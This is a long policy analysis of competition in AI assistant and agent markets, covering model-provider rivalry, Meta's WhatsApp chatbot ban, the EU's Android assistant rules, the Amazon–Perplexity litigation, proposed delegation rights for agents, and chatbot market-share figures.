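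Providers already write the rules for choosing among services, but biased selection is still a prediction, and the motive for it varies by market. OpenAI owns no restaurants, so it gains nothing by favoring one unless it is paid to. It could still charge all of them for access, as Facebook charged Zynga. Google has a more direct interest in many searches because it has its own maps, video and shopping services to promote.

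The steering argument also assumes that people rely mainly on one assistant and usually accept what it picks. Critics who expect competition to restrain providers doubt this, because users who dislike one assistant's suggestions can open another. Others agree that whoever controls the first screen will steer demand, but argue that Apple, Google and Microsoft can decide which assistant opens by default. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic may need access to users as much as the travel company does.

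## The argument that competition among model providers will prevent it

Many economists and competition lawyers think rivalry among model providers will stop any one of them from imposing harsh terms on the software built on its models. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a 2026 white paper from ICLE, makes this case at length. The DMA is the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that places special duties on companies regulators have designated as gatekeepers. ICLE argues that lawmakers wrote it with the largest existing platforms in mind and that AI markets may develop differently. ICLE describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and the white paper names no funders.

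*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) identifies three features that helped a few companies take over search and social media: network effects, free services, and feedback loops in which users' data improve a service, which attracts more users. It finds all three weak or missing in generative AI. Three of the four researchers work at the consultancy Charles River Associates and have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on AI antitrust matters. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined an Anthropic advisory council after the team had collected its data.

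### Leaving one at a time

Unlike Facebook users, ChatGPT users can switch to Claude even if their friends don't, because an answer about a tax form is no better when their friends use the same assistant. A rival can therefore win users one at a time, which Google+ could not do against Facebook.

Free services also protect a leader, since a newcomer cannot undercut them. Running a large model costs money on every request, so providers charge for their better models and newcomers can compete on price. Price competition matters more for apps, which pay for what they use, than for the many people on ChatGPT's free version. However, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that a cost per request favours companies that own more of the supply chain or can cover the cost from other businesses; Google has both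 advantages.

### What a provider learns from its users

A provider could still pull ahead by learning more from its users than smaller rivals learn from theirs. The size of its lead depends on whether each additional user improves the model less than the one before. Suppose user data can add up to 10 points to a model's quality, and a provider with n million users gains 10 × n ÷ (n + 1) points. A provider with 100 million users gains 9.9 points and one with 10 million gains 9.1, so the smaller provider can win if its model is one point better in other respects. But if every million users added 0.1 points, the larger provider would gain 10 points and the smaller one 1, and few newcomers could close that gap.

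Tucker (2024), in *How does competition policy need to change*, expects the first data to improve a prediction a great deal and later data to improve it only slightly. (Tucker, an MIT economist, has consulted for many technology companies and publishes a list of them.) One source of data can also often replace another. A company that wants to know which households will buy toys can look at past purchases, visits to toy shops or the videos people watch. Tucker allows for exceptions where privacy or copyright rules leave one company with the only usable source, or where a task needs complete coverage, as when a city times its traffic lights from live data.

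Tucker's article treats AI as a cheaper way to make predictions. Tucker later said in the slides *How does Competition Policy need to change* that this view "seems wrong in 2025". The evidence on diminishing returns comes from prediction tasks, so it may not apply to an agent that learns from hours of trial and error in customers' software.

Schrepel and Pentland's work supports the competition argument only in part. In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* (2023), they agree that a provider's ten-millionth user teaches it less than its first, and they expect strong competition among models tuned to one person or company. For general models such as ChatGPT, however, they think growth leads to more growth, because more users bring more money for exclusive data, a better reputation and more partners. They expect this to make the larger companies dominant, and think those companies could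 stay dominant even after smaller ones matched their quality. The 2025 journal version still warns that a handful of companies could freeze the market. In a talk, *The competitive battleground between foundation models*, Schrepel went further and predicted concentration on "just a couple models".

An assistant's memory of a particular user is a different problem, because even a rival with a billion users cannot learn from other people's data that this one is vegan, has a bad knee and hates early flights. Providers might then compete hard for people who have not yet chosen an assistant, while long-standing users put up with worse treatment unless they can take their history with them.

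### Newcomers and the cost of joining them

ICLE's best evidence is the success of OpenAI and Anthropic. If data and existing customers decided which AI companies succeed, Google should have won. It owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Google researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yet Asoni and colleagues write that Google's work on generative AI stayed largely theoretical until OpenAI released ChatGPT. ICLE concludes that many barriers to entry are lower than regulators had feared.

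But OpenAI and Anthropic are now among the companies whose power is in question. Their rise shows that an established company cannot easily carry its dominance into a new kind of product, but not whether another newcomer could dislodge OpenAI from assistants or Anthropic from coding.

Their rise also took a great deal of money. ICLE cites OpenAI's March 2026 announcement that it had raised $122 billion, and a report that Google would invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. A company can evidently enter the market without Google's data, but so far it has needed funding that few can raise, sometimes from a competitor.

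Tucker expected high costs to last only briefly because the cost of storing and processing data has always fallen. Tucker considered the objection that companies would use the savings to build bigger models, but replied that costs had so far fallen faster than computing needs had grown. This still seems right for a model as good as last year's. But spending has risen sharply for the best models, whose training cost Tucker put at $20 million to $100 million.

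### What an app can fall back on

App developers can leave a model provider more easily than developers could leave Facebook. A request to a model is mostly ordinary text, so an app can send the same request to several models, compare the answers and shift its work to whichever is best or cheapest. About 80% of the organisations in Asoni and colleagues' survey used more than one model, though only 0.5% of the people invited replied. The 80% also includes firms whose staff use one model for email and another for code, even if neither model could do the other's job.

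Open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge, even if they all raise prices at once. Suppose an app could run an open model for $60,000 a month. Switching would cost $240,000, which the owner wants to recover within a year, or $20,000 a month. Suppose the closed model's better answers also earn the app an extra $50,000 a month. The owner will then stay with the closed model until its price passes $130,000 a month. If the open model were just as good, the limit would be $80,000 a month.

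The limit therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. As of December 2026, the best open models are some months behind the best closed models. This gap matters most to apps such as coding tools, whose competitors may have the newest model.

Switching to another model can also become harder as a product is used. In a coding app, each suggestion that a programmer accepts or rejects helps the developer adapt the product to the model that made it. A developer who keeps the product working with a second model avoids some of this difficulty, but has to do extra testing.

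Open models also depend on companies choosing to publish them. In 2024 Meta said it would not release Llama, its open model, in the European Union because the regulations were uncertain. Tucker uses this as a warning to regulators, but it should also concern developers whose apps rely on open models. They can keep a model they have already downloaded, but it will fall behind if the company doesn't release a successor. Schrepel and Pentland would let developers of open models pool money and technical knowledge without risking antitrust penalties.

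### Why rival assistants may not protect a hotel

The competition argument is weaker for businesses that need assistants to reach customers. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2025), in *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, think ChatGPT probably cannot become dominant by learning from user data. But they see more potential in the kind of loop that helped the iPhone, where users attracted app developers and their apps attracted more users.

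That loop is strongest when developers build for only one platform. Bringing an iPhone app to Android took substantial extra work, whereas a connector that follows the open MCP standard can run in several assistants. A large directory of connectors should therefore protect ChatGPT less than the App Store protected the iPhone, unless the connectors rely on features that only OpenAI offers.

According to ICLE's summary, Hagiu and Wright (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* that AI search is the most serious threat to Google Search in years, and that agents could weaken online marketplaces by giving sellers another route to buyers. But agents might only replace one kind of gatekeeper with another. A provider with more users could learn to make better recommendations and then charge sellers substantial fees for access.

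This prediction is consistent with Asoni and colleagues' doubts about ChatGPT's data because it concerns a different task. They note that it is harder to improve a model from conversations than a search engine from searches. When an agent books a hotel, however, the provider can see whether the guest accepted the choice, cancelled or complained, and thousands of such outcomes would help it choose for the next guest.

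Hagiu and Wright's analysis thus points to lasting competition only if learning from users levels off at a size that several rivals can reach and sellers are available through several assistants. If agents' recommendations keep improving with every booking, it points to a dominant assistant.

ICLE similarly concedes that assistants and agents may put their providers "in a potential gatekeeping position without requiring vertical integration", which here means without the providers owning businesses that compete with those the assistant recommends.

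Competition among model providers does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose three providers compete, and each traveller uses only one provider's assistant. A hotel that leaves one assistant loses that assistant's travellers, whatever the other two offer. If a booking earns the hotel $30 before any fee, each provider can charge nearly $30. The competition benefits travellers, who get free services, but not the hotel. The hotel's protection comes from travellers using more than one channel for the same trip. If half of an assistant's travellers would find the hotel anyway through a channel that charges no fee, the hotel would keep half of those bookings after leaving, so it would refuse any fee above $15.

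### Acting too early or too late

ICLE says regulators can make two opposite mistakes. If they act early, they have to guess how the market will develop. ICLE notes that lawmakers based nearly every duty in the DMA on a particular large company's past conduct, and that many of those duties target self-preferencing. A ban on self-preferencing would not help a hotel charged high fees by an assistant whose provider owns no hotels.

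Early rules can also weaken the market leader's rivals. In the US case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta refused to bar Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, because Google's competitors promote their own AI products in the same way. ICLE argues that such a ban would have reduced the competitive pressure on ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant.

Schrepel and Pentland worry more about the cost of compliance. They cite research finding that about a third of apps disappeared after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, and that launches of new apps then fell by half. But the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones. Schrepel and Pentland recommend placing the heaviest duties on large companies, which would avoid much of this harm.

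Waiting also has drawbacks. Lawmakers passed the DMA because they thought ordinary competition cases came too late, and ICLE accepts that the same reasoning may apply to AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* says regulators are alert now because they missed warning signs in earlier digital markets, including takeovers of young competitors that they allowed.

Market power is also hard to regulate once it has formed. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a supplier of AI that charges other businesses both for access and for use. Access fees keep some businesses out of the market, and usage fees raise the costs of the rest. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier recovers the money through the other.

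Whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. Regulators can repeal an unnecessary rule, but they cannot bring back products that companies never built because of it. A late rule cannot revive businesses that have already closed. ICLE urges restraint but admits that waiting too long could let new gatekeepers establish themselves. In its 2026 review, the European Commission left the DMA unamended for now.

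Schrepel and Pentland propose rules that adjust as evidence comes in. A regulator would announce in advance what it will measure and what results would lead it to tighten or relax a rule. In the meantime, competition authorities would watch the providers of general models for exclusive contracts, tying one product to another, and discrimination that cuts rivals off from users. The largest providers would also have to run automated audits that alert regulators when a system's outputs move outside set limits. Audits that also covered response times could help catch a provider that slows its answers to a competing app.

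## The argument that existing platforms will control access to users

Some people expect the companies that control phones, messaging apps and marketplaces to decide how much access model providers get. Most people open ChatGPT on a phone that runs Apple's or Google's software, and they spend much of the day in apps owned by companies such as Meta. An agent that shops or books for someone must also get into websites whose owners may not want it there. People who fear model providers and people who trust competition to restrain them both tend to assume instead that anyone can open an assistant and use it.

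Since 2025, regulators and courts have dealt with disputes over Meta shutting rival assistants out of WhatsApp, Google keeping some Android functions for its own assistant, and Amazon trying to stop an agent from shopping in its customers' accounts.

### WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than three billion users, and companies use the WhatsApp Business API to exchange messages with customers there. By 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity were using this API to offer their assistants as contacts that anyone could message. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT this way.

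In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the WhatsApp Business API to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose assistant. Existing services had until 15 January 2026 to leave. A hotel chain could still answer guests with an AI chatbot, because its main business is hotels. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp.

Meta said that it had designed the API for businesses serving their customers and that chatbots were straining its systems. It also said that people could still reach other assistants through app stores and the web. The strain may have been real, but a volume limit or a charge would have addressed it more directly than a ban on one kind of company.

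The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Meta was shutting rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit them in Europe for a year, for a fee per message. The Commission brought charges in April, taking the provisional view that the fee would keep rivals out much as the ban had. In June it issued an interim order requiring Meta to give them free access until the investigation ends, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order is meant to protect competitors while the Commission decides whether Meta broke the law.

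The dispute over the fee matters because chatbots exchange many messages. Suppose Meta charged five cents for each reply and a person asked ten questions a day. The chatbot's provider would owe Meta $15 a month for that person, who might pay the provider nothing. The same price would barely affect a hotel that sends one booking confirmation.

WhatsApp's ban shows that the owner of a popular app can remove an assistant by changing the app's terms, but not that the assistant needed the app. ChatGPT's audience on WhatsApp was small compared with its total audience today, most of which came to it directly. A lesser-known assistant would probably have lost more, because being available in an app people already use helps most when they would not otherwise look for the assistant.

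### Android

Google makes both the Android operating system and the Gemini assistant that runs on Android phones. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for designated gatekeepers, requires Google to let outside companies use Android's functions on terms equivalent to its own. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out how this requirement applies to AI assistants. Google had objected that further rules would put users' privacy and security at risk.

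A phone assistant needs a way for the user to call it up, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act, and computing resources. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares the Commission's final decision with its April draft, which covered thirteen functions. The Commission dropped one that produces suggestions across apps. Google may require certification for five of the remaining twelve.

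| What the assistant needs | Functions open without certification | Functions that may need certification |
|---|---|---|
| To be called up | A long press on the home button or navigation bar; a spoken wake word | None |
| To know what the user is doing | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Data that other apps store on the phone; continuous awareness of the user's situation |
| To act | None | Actions that other apps make available; operating other apps' screens as a person would; opening apps and changing settings |
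| To run | Models already on the phone; the assistant's own models; work in the background; information from other services | None |

A rival can therefore come close to matching Gemini without Google's approval if it only answers questions, but not if it acts for the user, because every function that lets it act may require a certificate.

Google, or a certification body that it approves, will issue the certificates. The conditions include "advanced reasoning capabilities" and adequate protection against the main risks of agents, and Google must turn these into tests. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of conduct that could cause serious and immediate harm to users, but the decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

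The Commission had refused Apple this kind of discretion in an earlier decision about opening iPhone functions to other companies, reasoning that a gatekeeper's trust in a third party is subjective and that outsiders cannot verify it. Wolters Kluwer's preferred explanation for the change is that the Commission considers agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That is plausible, since software that can operate a banking app could do more damage than headphones. The added risk is a good reason to test rival assistants, but it does not explain why their main competitor should run the tests.

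The final decision will also make it harder for outsiders to check whether Google complies. The April draft required Google to provide APIs for several functions, and any developer could have called those APIs and compared the results with the documentation. In places, the final decision requires only a result and lets Google choose how to deliver it. Google must still publish a final report on each function, but it has to publish its monthly reports only if the Commission asks.

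Google has until August 2027 to open most of the functions and until August 2028 to open the wake word. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027. Gemini therefore keeps its advantage for at least another eight months, in a market where the leading model has often changed several times in a year.

### The iPhone

Apple can also choose which outside assistant it offers iPhone users. Under a 2024 deal, it added ChatGPT to Siri and to the iPhone's writing tools for users who turn it on. In August 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok assistant, accused Apple of also favouring ChatGPT in the App Store. Apple denied it. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, notes that the rival apps DeepSeek and Perplexity had both reached the top of the store's rankings, which weakens the accusation.

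xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month in a federal court in Texas. It argued that the Siri deal shut other assistants out of the iPhone, and a judge let the case go forward that autumn. This is a different complaint from the one about rankings, because an app can top the store and still have no place inside Siri.

Default positions on existing platforms can be very valuable. Google has paid Apple an estimated $15 billion to $20 billion a year to be the iPhone's default search engine. In January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's AI models, even though OpenAI had the most widely used assistant.

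### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent. A customer who has logged into Amazon can ask the agent to find and buy a product. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the agent takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The browser, running on the customer's own computer, carries out those instructions on Amazon's site.

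Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet broke Amazon's terms of service by concealing when an agent was doing the shopping. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

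Amazon's suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that its users were the ones visiting Amazon. In March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon and issued an injunction barring Perplexity's agent from customers' accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge thought the agent's access might be illegal even though customers had allowed it. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the injunction on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect.

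On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. The hacking law applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the agent is a tool and that the person using it is the one who enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider.

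The ruling protects agents less than it may seem to. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited it to the hacking laws and the facts of the case. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the customers instead. Amazon may not need to go to court, because a customer who risks losing an account, with its order history and subscriptions, has good reason to stop using the agent.

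The ruling also depends on where the agent runs. Comet visits Amazon from the customer's own computer. Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, runs on machines in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers may be the ones accessing Amazon's. A court could reasonably treat the two agents differently.

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. In *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords, which are kept in separate secure storage.

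*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity and that the case is back in the district court. In the new complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more heavily on contract law. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

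Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits less well when the shopper already has an Amazon account and wants help using it, because a delivery app lists restaurants and takes orders from its own customers. Amazon may also have commercial motives. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product would mostly bypass sponsored listings. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant.

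Unlike a hotel that worries about its place in ChatGPT, Amazon can refuse an agent without losing most of its shoppers, because they know Amazon and can go straight to its site. The argument that existing platforms will control access is therefore strongest where an agent must act inside a service that people already use heavily. It is weaker for assistants that mainly answer questions, as ChatGPT's growth shows.

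### Agents as a way around platforms

Some researchers instead expect agents that work for users to weaken every platform, including Amazon. Companies keep their software closed partly because connecting it to other software costs money, and partly because easy connections would help customers leave. Marro and Torr argue that agents undermine both reasons.

An agent can make it cheaper to connect two companies' services by reading their technical documentation and writing the code that translates between them. This matters more as the number of services grows, because linking twenty services directly to one another takes 190 connections, and someone has to repair them whenever a service changes.

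Refusing to offer an API also does less to keep customers from leaving, since an agent can use the company's website instead. If agents become reliable enough, a user could keep accounts with several competing services and have an agent move information among them. Had such agents existed in 2013, users of the local social network Circle might have asked one to read their friends' names from Facebook after Facebook withdrew its API. Circle would still have had to find those friends on its own service, but it might have kept some of its growth.

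The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity supports the technical half of this argument, because Perplexity apparently got past Amazon's barrier in a day. The later events count against the other half, because they show that an agent that can get in has no secure right to stay. Amazon can sue a company that publishes an agent, and Muse's users were blocked however capable the agent was.

Marro and Torr accept some limits on agents. They want services to set clear rules on how often an agent may visit and to charge it where appropriate, so that platforms can recover their costs. But as the WhatsApp dispute shows, a platform allowed to charge for access may be able to set a price that no rival can pay, so someone has to decide what a fair price is.

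### A right to send an agent

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a legal right for account holders to let an automated helper act in their name. The helper could do only what the user may already do by hand in the account, and the user could withdraw permission at any time. The right would not give outside companies their own claim to a platform's data or APIs.

The model has a user, a company that makes an agent, and a platform. Each invests before the three know how they will divide the gains, because no contract can anticipate every change in technology. They then bargain, and each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. The result depends on what the user and the agent could achieve without the platform's consent.

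Suppose an agent that shops for one customer creates $90 of value a year, and its maker must first spend $32 adapting it to the platform.

If the platform can veto the agent, nothing happens unless all three agree. Each is equally necessary, so each gets $30. With that share, the agent's maker would lose $2, so it never builds the agent and the whole gain is lost.

If the user has an unconditional right to send the agent, the user and the maker can create perhaps $60 without the platform's help. The Shapley values are then $40 each for the user and the maker and $10 for the platform. The maker now earns $8 after its costs, so it goes ahead.

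An unconditional right creates a different problem, because the agent's maker may have too little incentive to add safeguards. Suppose the agent also causes $20 of harm through fraud and leaked data, and safeguards costing $5 would prevent all of it. If the maker bears only $4 of the harm, it saves money by leaving the safeguards out.

Certified delegation, the arrangement Zhang and Xu prefer, protects an agent only if it meets standards such as those for security, user consent and record-keeping. In the example, the maker of a certified agent gets $40, pays $32 and $5, and keeps $3. Without the certificate, it would again be subject to the platform's veto and would lose money, so it installs the safeguards. Society gains $53, compared with $38 under the unconditional right and nothing under the veto.

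The platform's veto would be better for society if the harm were $70 and nobody could prevent it, because the agent would then cost society more than it was worth. Zhang and Xu also see a stronger case for platform control where agents could expose other people's private information, as they might on a social network. Their simulations illustrate how the arrangements work but do not estimate what would happen in a real dispute.

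The result also depends on the certifier testing agents honestly. Under the Android decision, Google sets the tests for its own rivals. It could reject a safe competitor by claiming it was insecure, and so regain most of the veto that certification is supposed to remove. An independent certifier would have less reason to do this, but it would need to know the platform well enough to judge the risks.

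Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position through moral and legal argument in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. (Boulos works at Imbue, an AI company.) The first of their three principles, delegation, is that someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, just as a website should not insist on one particular browser. They see a good reason to stop people from sharing accounts with friends, who might otherwise have paid, but they argue that this reason doesn't apply to agents, which would never have been paying customers.

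Under their transparency principle, a platform should disclose which agents it blocks and why, and an agent should identify itself and show that a user has authorised it. Under their third principle, proportional restriction, a platform may limit agents only to address a concrete risk. The limit must help reduce that risk, no milder measure may work as well, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits.

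Under these principles, Amazon could require Muse to identify itself and could act on evidence that Muse mishandles passwords, but it could not block Muse to protect its own assistant. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised product pages, but customers who send an agent have chosen to skip them. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising is a good enough reason to block agents either, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

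Losing advertising income is a harder problem for smaller sites. Amazon could make up some of the loss through prices or sellers' fees, but a small publisher may have no other income. Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will make small payments for what they read and that more AI companies will buy licences, but both sources of income are still developing. In the meantime, their third principle would allow limits based on real costs, such as traffic. Some platforms told them that an agent answering a single question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

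Requiring agents to identify themselves could also leave them worse off than they are now if legislators did not also limit platforms' power to refuse them. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block with a single rule, and Comet got back into Amazon by hiding its identity. Yet Pattison and colleagues consider transparency the most likely of their principles to become law. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on agents' access, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

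### The agent's maker as the new intermediary

Zhang and Xu's model has only one agent provider, so it cannot show what happens when one provider serves most of a platform's customers. Marro and Torr concede that their own proposal could move lock-in from platforms to agents. They cite Agranat and Gal's 2025 article on AI agents and network effects, *Fueling Concentration*, for the point that an agent service with enough users gains bargaining power over the businesses it deals with.

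Agents make shops easier to replace. Suppose a kitchenware shop makes $10 on each of its 1,000 monthly orders, and agents from one company place 50 of them. If that company demanded a fee and the shop refused, the shop would lose at most $500 a month. If the company's agents placed 400 orders, the shop could lose up to $4,000 a month. The agent company would lose very little in either case, because its agents could buy the same pan elsewhere.

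A network effect could follow. Shops would make sure they worked well with the largest agent, which would then complete more purchases and attract more users. Exclusive prices for that agent's users would strengthen the effect, even if shops could connect to every agent at little cost.

Amazon is much harder to replace than a kitchenware shop. An agent that cannot buy from Amazon is less useful to many shoppers, so Amazon can refuse the agent access or demand good terms. Agents may therefore weaken small and medium-sized businesses before they weaken the largest platforms.

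A company can control access to its own platform while its agent seeks access to another company's. Meta kept rival assistants out of WhatsApp while its own agent was trying to access Amazon. Google decides which assistants can act on Android phones, and Amazon is working to keep Google's agent out of its store. Running an agent evidently does not make a company more willing to admit other companies' agents. If Google's agent becomes the main way people shop on Android phones, users will have exchanged one intermediary for another that also controls the phone.

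Marro and Torr reply that these are solvable engineering and governance problems. They want agents to record which services they considered and why they chose one, so that outsiders can look for favouritism. Such records would help expose an agent that always picks its owner's partners, but would do less about high fees, which a provider can charge every shop equally.

Marro and Torr put more weight on open-source agents, whose code anyone can inspect and change. An open agent such as OpenClaw can use the browser on a person's own computer, where that person is already logged in. Its users would find it easier to leave a model provider that favoured its partners, because they could keep the agent and switch models. Platforms can still act against these users, however, and the head of product at X, formerly Twitter, has threatened to ban users who experiment with this kind of automation. Meta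 can offer Amazon money or a partnership in return for access, which the volunteers behind an open-source agent usually cannot.

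## Do users and businesses stay with one model provider?

Most people reach AI through a company's own assistant, so the company's power over them depends partly on how readily they would leave. People who fear new gatekeepers expect customers to stay even if a provider gets worse, while those who trust competition expect them to switch. Since early 2025, ChatGPT has lost much of its lead among consumers, and by one count OpenAI has lost its lead in selling models to businesses. But most of that change seems to have come from rivals' growth rather than from customers leaving.

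### How far ChatGPT's lead has shrunk

Data firms disagree widely about ChatGPT's share because they count different things. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) compares estimates of visits to seven assistants' websites from the web-traffic company Similarweb. Such figures miss people who use phone apps (Epoch AI, *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) counts the people who open each phone app on a given day. Sensor Tower counts unique users across apps and websites, and Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports its figures. The marketing firm Graphite counts sessions, meaning each separate use of an app or website (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

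| What the figure counts | Source | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, worldwide | Momentic | February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Website visits, worldwide | Momentic | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Daily app users, worldwide | Apptopia | August 2025 | 73% | 9% | not given |
| Daily app users, worldwide | Apptopia | February 2026 | 57% | 25% | not given |
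| Unique users, apps and web | Hale | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Sessions, apps and web | EconoTimes | September 2026 | about 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

The 46% and the 81% can both be accurate. Suppose 100 people each use ChatGPT 50 times a month, and 60 of them also use Gemini five times a month. ChatGPT then has 63% of the two assistants' combined user counts (100 out of 160) and 94% of their sessions (5,000 out of 5,300). ChatGPT's share of users falls when people start using a second assistant, even if they keep using ChatGPT.

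Graphite also works from Similarweb's data, so phone apps probably explain most of the gap between its figure and Momentic's. ChatGPT's website had about 5.9 billion visits in September 2026, which leaves about 55 billion of Graphite's 61 billion ChatGPT sessions for the app. Some of those may be people looking at an old answer. Still, sessions better indicate where people take their requests, while user counts show how many people already have another provider to turn to.

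Some published figures for ChatGPT's market share are less reliable. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) put ChatGPT at about 78.5% of the mobile market in December 2025. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) gives Apptopia's figure for January 2026 as 45.3%. Statcounter, a web-analytics firm, put ChatGPT's share at 80% in September 2026 and 52% in October. Momentic thinks Statcounter is measuring clicks from assistants to other websites, not use of the assistants.

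Visits to ChatGPT's website barely changed, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while total visits to the seven assistants rose 27%. ChatGPT's share hit a low of 53.7% in May 2026, then partly recovered as Gemini's fell for four months in a row.

Some users did leave ChatGPT in early 2026. In February, OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, and Anthropic publicly declined a similar contract. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at roughly 200% above average in the week of 9 March, and that many of these users appeared to switch to Claude. Visits to Claude's website rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March, and passed a billion in September. New models and advertising probably contributed to this growth too.

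But the cause was a political decision that made the news. If a provider slowly started recommending worse hotels, its users would have nothing so obvious to react to.

Phone makers also appear to influence which AI assistants people use. *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a survey in which 73% of AI assistant users on Android reported using Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhone. PYMNTS attributes the gap to default placement, though some of it may reflect differences between people who buy Android phones and people who buy iPhones.

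### How many people use several assistants

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports from the same February 2026 survey that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI and 6% Claude. Including two smaller services, the shares add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user has used more than two chatbots.

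If half of adults use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, only about 6% use another chatbot but not ChatGPT. Since 24% use Gemini, at least 18% of adults must use both, or about four in ten ChatGPT users.

A minority of AI users regularly use more than one app. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) found that roughly 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in the same week. Blacker likewise reports that about 20% of AI users use at least two apps. According to *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* (Greider, 2026), a sponsored article by Sensor Tower, 6.4% of people with the ChatGPT app also have Claude on their phones.

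Audience overlap seems to be growing. Aigazine's *Gemini sees 23% audience overlap with ChatGPT by December 2025* reports a rise from 9% at the start of that year. Aigazine is a weak source, but its December figure is close to a16z's.

Many people keep the second assistant as a spare. Huang estimates that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month on it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. ChatGPT's app also has the highest share of monthly users who return on any given day, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026). These figures are evidence against the idea that people divide their requests evenly, though a spare is still useful to someone who decides to leave their main assistant.

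People who use a smaller chatbot almost always use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis on the OECD's AI site. A hotel that withdrew from Perplexity could therefore still reach most of Perplexity's users through a larger assistant. The hotel has much more to lose from leaving ChatGPT, because about 80% of ChatGPT's weekly web users don't open Gemini in the same week. Some of them would still find the hotel through a search engine or a booking site.

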